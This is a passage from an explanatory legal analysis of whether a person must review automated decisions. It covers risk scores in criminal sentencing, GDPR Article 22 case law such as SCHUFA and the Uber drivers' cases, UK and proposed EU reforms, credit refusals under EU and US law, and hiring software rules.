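| *Denis* (2020), 0.01 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021), causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | No appeal reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025), 0.07 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

In the first Sabah case, the defence lawyer argued that the software breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment (SoyaCincau, 2020). In *Denis* the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why, so other courts had no guidance on that argument. In *Sukerdi* the appeal court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the proper principles and considered the relevant facts.

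MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that judges followed the software's recommendation in a third of the cases that a Malaysian think tank analysed. The developer removed race from the data but trained the software on sentences from only five years. Even with much more data, a tool like this can only show what judges usually do. If judges had been too harsh on unemployed defendants, its recommendations could be too harsh as well.

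### Reasons and appeals

Speed matters much less in sentencing than in aviation or trading. A judge can read a report before the hearing and adjourn if something is unclear, so none of these laws sets a response time. They depend instead on the judge's duty to give reasons, which a higher court can review.

That works when the judge says openly what mattered. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which a dead man's family played an AI-generated video of him forgiving his killer, in words his sister had imagined. The judge praised the video, called it genuine and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. In September 2026 the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing hearing. It couldn't determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but the judge's remarks showed that he had relied on it.

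A risk score rarely leaves such clear evidence. Suppose a judge is inclined to give three years, sees a risk score of nine out of ten and settles on four. The judge can honestly explain the four years by the offender's long record, and the transcript will read the same as if the judge had never seen the score. A judge who mentions a score is also more likely to be reversed than one who doesn't.

A defendant's only remedy against a judge is usually an appeal, because judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. A US federal court upheld that immunity even for a judge who allegedly outsourced an entire ruling to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Northpointe wasn't a party to Loomis's case and didn't have to defend its formula there.

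Courts could make a risk score's influence easier to trace by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score. If the sentence then rose from three years to four, an appeal court could ask why. Neither *Loomis* nor Virginia's statute requires judges to record a provisional sentence.

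## When does European data protection law forbid a decision made by machine alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids banks, employers and most other organisations from making important decisions about people by machine alone, with three exceptions. The ban doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much that person must do. A separate EU directive restricts automated decisions by police and other criminal justice authorities. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since February 2026 it has allowed most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 too, but it was still unchanged in early December 2026.

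### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about someone that is based solely on automated processing and either has a legal effect or affects the person "similarly significantly". Cancelling someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of automated decisions include refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

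The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody complains. The court rejected the reading that the article's "right not to be subject to" these decisions protects only people who object.

An organisation may still decide by machine alone in three cases.

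| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An online lender has to answer thousands of loan applications a day |
| EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards | A tax authority uses software to detect evasion under a statute that permits this |
| The person has explicitly consented | An applicant chooses an instant automated answer when a human assessment is also available |

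The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Such decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

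The exceptions to Article 22's ban let a machine decide alone, though Baum and Laux note that many people read the article as requiring a human in the loop. That reading describes only the ban. A lender that relies on an exception can refuse a loan at once, and an employee looks at the case only if the applicant asks. The GDPR generally gives the lender a month to respond and doesn't suspend the refusal in the meantime, so the applicant may lose the flat or car they wanted the loan for while they wait.

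The GDPR places the duties in Article 22 on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, and not on the employee who reviews the cases. A controller that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having someone click "confirm". Human involvement has to be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

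Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee checks only that the name on the file matches the applicant's passport. The employee has handled the case, but nobody has considered whether the bank should lend. If the employee reads the whole file but needs a manager's permission to override the recommendation, the employee lacks the authority to change the result, although the manager might have it.

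The EDPS points out that reviewers with formal authority to override a system may still avoid doing so, for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. It suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly. This is practical advice rather than an interpretation of Article 22, but it is a sensible precaution for a company that can't tell how much its reviewers contribute.

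Under the guidelines, organisations should record how much people are involved in decisions and at what stage, as part of the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. The guidelines don't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must change.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of review in three judgments of 4 April 2023 about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeals in support of drivers in the UK and Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A Dutch court heard the cases because the companies' European operations were based in the Netherlands.

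In one of them, Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers over suspected fraud, which cut off their work through the app. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted in 2021 that this involvement was meaningful. But the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", as Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, summarises the ruling. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

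The outcome depended on the evidence in each driver's case. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that the refusal was wrong.

The court also applied Article 22 to everyday management, including systems that assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Although a single ride matters little, a system that allocates rides all day can determine what a driver earns. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind these systems, and the companies couldn't use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

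The drivers won their case, but in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber still hadn't fully complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### When the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the company that ran the software also deactivated the drivers. Credit decisions often involve two organisations, an agency that calculates a score and a bank that uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that only the bank made a decision.

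The woman who brought the case, whom the court called OQ, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

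The Court of Justice of the EU considered each part of Article 22 in turn:

- **A decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its examples show that the meaning is broad. It can include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA calculated the score automatically by profiling, so the calculation met this condition.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

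SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract.

The court reasoned that treating the score as only preparation for a decision could leave applicants without a useful explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score's logic, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain its own decision, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has that information.

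It also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank employee sign each refusal. If the employee follows almost every score, the agency's score still falls under the article. This is better than judging human involvement only at the last step, when the score may already have determined the outcome.

But the test is awkward because whether an agency has made a decision depends on how its customer uses the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a certain score, while another looks closely at income and refuses 55. The agency has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, although it did the same calculation for both. The court didn't say how strong the reliance must be, and an agency may not know how its customers use its scores.

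The judgment still allows credit scoring where one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The reasoning could extend well beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection authority discussed the judgment's impact on AI the day it was issued, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, and pointed out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, much as they use credit agencies. A company that sells suitability scores to employers could be in much the same position as SCHUFA if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

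### What explanation the person is owed

People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know its basis. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU clarified what this means.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more.

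An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the ruling became final. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so on the grounds that the agency had already provided enough information, although it had provided nothing new since the ruling.

The agency's disclosures were also hard to reconcile with the refusal. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. A court-appointed expert thought that, to check whether the information was accurate, CK needed, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

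The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

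The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such an explanation is much more useful to most people than an equation, but it doesn't let them check whether the company is telling the truth, which was the Austrian court's main worry. If the company had really rejected her because of her postcode, the same explanation could sound just as convincing.

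The court's ruling on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't decide the outcome in advance, so Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret.

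Under the EU approach, an independent body can examine a secret formula even if the affected person never sees it. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose risk score came from such a formula, had no comparable procedure. But the EU procedure requires someone to bring a complaint first, and the Court of Justice gave its answer in CK's dispute more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

### Does a nominal reviewer defeat the rule?

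Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a barristers' chambers, points out that lawyers have long worried about the word "solely". If a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, and the company no longer needs an exception or has to offer human intervention under Article 22. The applicant may also lose the right to an explanation under Article 15. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to hire the cheapest reviewer whose involvement might count as meaningful.

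The law largely prevents companies from avoiding the ban by adding a token reviewer. The regulators' guidelines treat such a reviewer as no reviewer, and the Amsterdam court applied much the same standard to Uber. Under SCHUFA, a credit agency can't rely on a reviewer at the bank who nearly always follows its scores. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, including lawfulness, so a company shouldn't be able to succeed just by asserting that somebody looked at the file.

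Enforcement is a much bigger problem, because a rejected applicant who gets a letter with an employee's name on it can't tell whether that employee spent two seconds or 20 minutes on the case.

Regulators could learn much more from a company's records. A reviewer who handled 400 files in an eight-hour shift had an average of 72 seconds for each. The regulator could ask whether anyone could read a typical file in that time, which files the reviewer opened, and what happened the last time somebody overruled the system. Article 22 would be easier to enforce if companies had to keep these records and produce them on request.

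The EU AI Act makes adding a nominal reviewer less useful, because its right to an explanation can apply even when a decision isn't solely automated. But people probably can't rely on that right before December 2027.

### The UK permits most automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by machine alone without relying on one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful reason to use the data, but this can be its own "legitimate interests" if they outweigh the person's.

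Suppose a delivery company's software suspends couriers whose location data looks suspicious. In the EU, the company has to show that automating the decision is necessary for its contract with the couriers, that a law authorises it, or that the couriers explicitly consented. In the UK, it can generally automate the decision if it tells couriers about it and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

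The UK kept a ban on decisions made by machine alone that use sensitive data, with two exceptions. An organisation can make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or allowed by law.

The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the regulators' idea is now part of the statute. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying when involvement is or isn't meaningful. This power could give companies clearer standards than the EU guidelines do, but a future government could use it to approve very superficial reviews. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the Court of Justice decided it after EU case law stopped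 binding them.

One argument for the UK's approach is that it gives companies less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. A lender that can openly automate its refusals might assign its few experienced staff to the cases that applicants contest, instead of having them skim thousands of files, and that could produce better reviews. But this helps only people who contest a decision, and those who most need help may be the least likely to do so.

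### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would still allow them only in the same three cases as the current text. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban, which is true of the wording.

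The more important change concerns contracts. Under the current guidelines, an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. The Commission explains, in text reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), that under the proposal a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. A small bank with 40 loan applications a week could have an employee read them all, so today it would struggle to justify full automation. Under the proposal, it could automate the decisions anyway. Since a lender always has to decide whether to lend, the contract exception could cover nearly every loan application.

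| | EU law now | Commission's proposal | UK law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed only in the same three cases | Allowed, except for most uses of sensitive data |
| Contract exception if a human could decide equally well | Doubtful | Available | Not needed for most decisions |
| Human intervention on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

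EU governments have resisted part of the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's 21 May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also appeared to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could make. If that combination became law, the ban's wording would seem as strict as before, but the contract exception would be broader.

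The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament's members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that tracks them.

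## Must a person review a refusal of credit?

A lender in the EU must have a person review a refusal if software helped to assess the applicant and the applicant asks for a review. In the United States, no general federal rule entitles a refused applicant to human review, but the lender must provide specific and accurate reasons. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a person to approve the refusal before the lender sends it. The EU's credit directive doesn't apply in the UK, where applicants rely mainly on the right to human intervention in data protection law.

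### The European right to a review

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18 gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. A bank that has an experienced employee read every file may fall outside Article 22, but Article 18 still applies if software also scored the applicant.

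On request, the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Applicants can also give their views and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Either can be wrong even if the other is right. Suppose a bank's software estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting at 6%, and the bank refuses everyone above 5%. A reviewer might find that 6% is too high because the software missed a second income, or might accept the 6% but decide that the 5% limit is too strict for a small loan.

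The applicant has no right to the loan itself. Under a recital, a review need not lead to credit, and Article 18 forbids lending unless the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay as agreed. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what the reviewer must read. An employee who only reran the same score on the same data would have reviewed very little, but the applicant would struggle to prove that this had happened.

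Some of the directive's protections don't depend on human review. Lenders can't use health data or information from social networks to assess creditworthiness, and they can't base the assessment only on someone's credit history.

EU countries had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27 member states because they had not notified it that they had fully written the directive into national law, according to CNA, the Cyprus News Agency. An annex from the European Commission (2026) dates Estonia's case to January. The law firm A&L Goodbody reported in May 2026 that Ireland had not yet published its legislation.

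A country that received a letter may still have a law in place. France received one, although Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists it as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025. Where national law is missing, applicants have to rely on the GDPR, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. From December 2027, the Act requires lenders to have competent people oversee these systems. That could make the review under Article 18 of the directive more useful, because the article specifies little about the reviewer.

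The entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank has good reason to block a stolen identity quickly and to keep its detection methods secret from thieves. But a fraud filter can also block an honest applicant by mistake, and that person is refused credit just like someone with a low score. The applicant may find it harder to use Article 18, because the filter checks identity or honesty rather than the ability to repay. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply.

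Lenders will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a credit-scoring system. Most private companies that use other high-risk systems don't have this duty. The lender must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

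For example, a bank might plan to have staff check the foreign records of recent immigrants, because their credit histories are short. If it expected 3,000 refusals a day and had two reviewers, the assessment should show before launch that two are too few. But the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, so a bank with a weak one may still be able to launch.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has compared the Act with existing financial law. The comparison covered credit scoring, according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025). According to Linklaters, the EBA found that the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement banks' existing duties on risk management, record-keeping and major IT incidents. The EBA saw no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, Regulation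 Tomorrow reports.

That is reassuring about paperwork, but less so about reviews of refusals. A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025) lists the 2008 Consumer Credit Directive, since replaced by the 2023 directive, among the laws the EBA compared.

### What counts as a reason in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Since 1976 the Act has also required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes or improve their chances next time.

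The reasons given for a refusal must be specific and must be the principal ones. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), collects the main rules.

| What the letter gives as the reason | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The applicant didn't reach the lender's minimum score | No |
| The lender's internal policy | No |
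| "Insufficient income", because it is the closest box on a standard form, when the software actually marked down the applicant's old car | No |
| "Age of automobile", when this was a principal reason | Yes, even if the applicant can't see the connection |

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason such as "length of employment" can be enough, even if the lender doesn't say how many months the applicant needed.

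Even with a simple scorecard, lenders have some choice about which reason for refusal comes first. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare the applicant's points for each factor either with those of applicants who just passed or with those of all applicants. In this invented example, the two comparisons put different reasons first.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
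|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Payment record | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The applicant does worst on time in the job when compared with those who just passed (20 points below average), but worst on debt when compared with everyone (25 points below). A lender can avoid the problem by listing both factors.

Complex models are harder to explain because their factors don't just add up. Suppose a model accepts people with either short employment or high debts, but refuses people with both. Neither factor has a fixed number of points. Lenders often use a separate method afterwards to estimate how much each factor contributed. The CFPB warned in the circular that these explanations only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate them.

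One check is to rerun the application with a longer period of employment. If the score barely changes, "length of employment" probably wasn't a principal reason. This test has its own weakness, because changing one fact can create an unrealistic applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

In the CFPB's view, a lender that couldn't identify accurate reasons for refusing credit couldn't lawfully use the model. The duty to give reasons therefore limits which models lenders may use, but it doesn't require a person to review the refusal.

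### The circulars have gone, but the duty remains

A second CFPB circular, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), explained that lenders can rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal.

The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only when necessary and when this would reduce the burden on companies, and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from the consumer law centre NCLC, points out that the notice didn't question the content of any of the documents. Both circulars were still listed as withdrawn in April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

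*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a company that sells fraud-prevention tools, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject in May. The description closely matches the 2022 circular, so Liput may have confused the two. The legal duty is the same either way, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

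The CFPB has changed other parts of Regulation B but left the duty to give reasons in place. It proposed the changes in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A separate rule covers data on small business lending (KPMG, 2026).

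Eliminating the effects test makes those reasons less powerful. Suppose a model marks down everyone who has lived at their address for less than three years, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. The lender can accurately give "length of residence" as the reason. Under the old rule, an applicant could still challenge the practice because of its effect, but Regulation B no longer allows a challenge based on effect alone. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning about a similar risk, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

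Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. One is in the District of Columbia (NCLC). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the other in October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### One application in two systems

Suppose Jana applies online for a car loan of €6,000 in Slovakia or $6,000 in Ohio, and software refuses her within three seconds. She started her job four months ago, and a credit database wrongly lists someone else's unpaid phone bill under her name. Vixio lists Slovakia as having fully transposed the directive, and the table is based on the assumption that Slovak law follows the directive's text closely.

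| What Jana receives | In Slovakia | In Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | From the lender, without delay, with notice of the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision | From the lender, within 30 days of a completed application |
| The reasons | From the lender, if she asks for an explanation; Article 18 sets no deadline | From the lender, with the refusal or within 30 days of her request, which she has 60 days to make |
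| The credit data | From the lender, without undue delay: the result of the database check, the database's details and the categories of data | From the lender, usually with the refusal: the credit agency's name, any score it used and the key factors behind the score |
| Her full credit record | From the database's operator, generally within a month of her request | From the agency, free if she asks within 60 days |
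| A correction | From the database's operator, which generally has a month to respond | From the agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate |
| A new decision | From the lender, after a human review if she asks for one; Article 18 sets no deadline | Nothing unless the lender agrees to reconsider or she applies again |

The Ohio lender may have to tell her more at the start than the Slovak lender does. Its letter might list "delinquent obligations" and "length of employment", while the Slovak lender has to disclose the database result but can leave the other reasons until she asks. The key factors behind a credit score can't replace the lender's own reasons, because the lender may have refused her for something that isn't in the score.

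Jana's rights under American law also depend on where the lender got its data, as PYMNTS notes for rental history. If the phone bill came from a credit agency, the lender has to name the agency, and she can dispute the entry there. Those duties don't apply to a record she uploaded herself.

But in Slovakia she can send the lender proof that the bill isn't hers and ask it to look again. In Ohio, the agency might delete the bill after three weeks, but the lender would not have to reopen her application. Colorado will add a right to correct inaccurate data behind an AI refusal from 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

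### Why the review comes afterwards

Suppose an online lender receives 10,000 applications a day and refuses 3,000. If a person spent 15 minutes on each refusal before it went out, the lender would need 94 people working eight-hour days. If people reviewed refusals only on request, and 5% of refused applicants asked, it would need five. Applicants also want quick answers, especially when they are paying at a checkout.

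A lender can reverse a refusal, so reviewing it later is far more defensible than reviewing a missile launch later, even if the delay harms the applicant. But under Article 18, a lender can't cancel a signed agreement because it assessed the borrower badly, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information. Lenders therefore have their own reasons to prevent mistaken approvals, but applicants largely have to find mistaken refusals themselves.

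With this many decisions, people exercise much of their control by testing the model and setting its thresholds before use. US regulators call the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model "model risk". Their 2011 guidance told banks that competent people who hadn't built the model should challenge its assumptions and check its results.

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to AI models but not to generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The regulators also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*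 (2026).

The new guidance doesn't require anyone to review a refusal, and it isn't binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank still has a commercial reason to test whether its model predicts defaults. It has much less reason to find creditworthy people the model refuses, because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid.

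Outside scrutiny of refusals may be getting weaker too. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) relays a report that the CFPB expected to carry out fewer than 70 examinations in 2026. The agency averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though the two measures may not match exactly. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint made in November by the advocacy group Better Markets. The group said that AI guidance from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, failed to address the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

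### Who answers for a bought score

In the United States, the lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal even if another company built the model. Regulation B itself places this duty on the lender, though FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* drew the point from the 2022 circular. A lender that buys a secret scoring model therefore needs a contract that gives it the real reasons for each refusal. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks the rules for any actual loss and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The credit agency has its own duty to investigate disputes and to follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate.

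EU law divides the responsibility further. The lender owes the applicant the explanation and review that Article 18 requires, whoever supplied the score. After the SCHUFA ruling, an agency whose score largely determines the outcome also has duties under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the company that supplies the scoring system will usually be the provider and the lender the deployer. EIMF's *EU AI Act* explains that a bank that builds its own system may be both.

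The American arrangement is easier for an applicant to use, because the lender can't blame the supplier. The European one is more likely to reach the company that can repair a faulty model. Neither makes the reviewer personally responsible for the lender's duties.

### Do reasons or reviews protect applicants better?

Whether reasons or a review helps more depends on why the applicant was refused. Jana needs specific information to discover the phone bill, and a review would then get her a new decision sooner. Reasons are less useful to a freelancer who missed payments during an illness two years ago and has since recovered. "Late payments" would be an accurate reason, but only a reviewer could take a letter from the hospital into account. An applicant who can't afford the loan gains little from a review, but may learn from the reasons which debt to pay off first.

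Reasons are also better than human review for finding a faulty model. A reviewer sees one file at a time, and only if the applicant complains. A regulator with the reasons for 50,000 refusals could notice that "length of residence" appeared unusually often in one district.

If a legislature could require only one of these protections, reasons would probably be the better choice. Every refused applicant can get them, and without them an applicant who requests a review mostly has to guess what to challenge. A review helps only applicants who ask for one and whose reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.

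There is little need to choose between requiring reasons and requiring review. The EU could require lenders to put their main reasons in the refusal itself. The United States could make a lender reopen an application when a credit agency corrects an error that contributed to the refusal. Reopening applications shouldn't cost much, since Regulation B already requires lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months.

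## Must a person decide who is hired?

In the United States, an employer may generally let software reject job applicants without anyone reading their applications. The main laws on hiring software require notices, tests or records and prohibit discrimination, but they seldom require a person to make the decision. EU law is stricter. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated rejections, and a new directive requires a person to make any decision to close a worker's account on a platform such as Uber.

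This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Does a person have to decide? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California's civil rights rules | No | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | No, though some applicants may be able to opt out or appeal to a person | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 |
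| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No, but rejected applicants can ask for a human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No, but competent people must oversee the system | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or close an account | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |

### The applications nobody opens

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications for a trainee programme, and a recruiter needs six minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. If software ranks the applications and the recruiter reads only the top 100, the reading takes ten hours. A person still chooses who is hired, but 4,900 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

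The recruiter may be able to open any of those files and restore the applicant. In Baum and Laux's terms, that makes the recruiter a switch, but one with little reason to act, because the software doesn't indicate when a particular rejection is wrong. Unlike a pilot or a missile crew, the employer could take longer to decide, but it is short of staff.

A quicker check is to read a random sample of the rejections. If 2% of the 4,900 were strong candidates, 98 people would have lost a fair chance, and a sample of 200 would include about four of them. Reading the sample would take 20 hours and could show that the ranking was faulty, though it wouldn't identify the other 94 or so. None of the American laws in the table requires this check.

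### New York City's test for discretion

Local Law 144 applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring* says the employer must also publish a summary of the audit, tell applicants about the tool, and tell them that they may request an accommodation or an alternative selection process. But the city's rules don't require the employer to provide an alternative process, so it can refuse an applicant's request for a human assessment.

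The rules also define "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, a score, ranking or similar output meets the definition in three situations.

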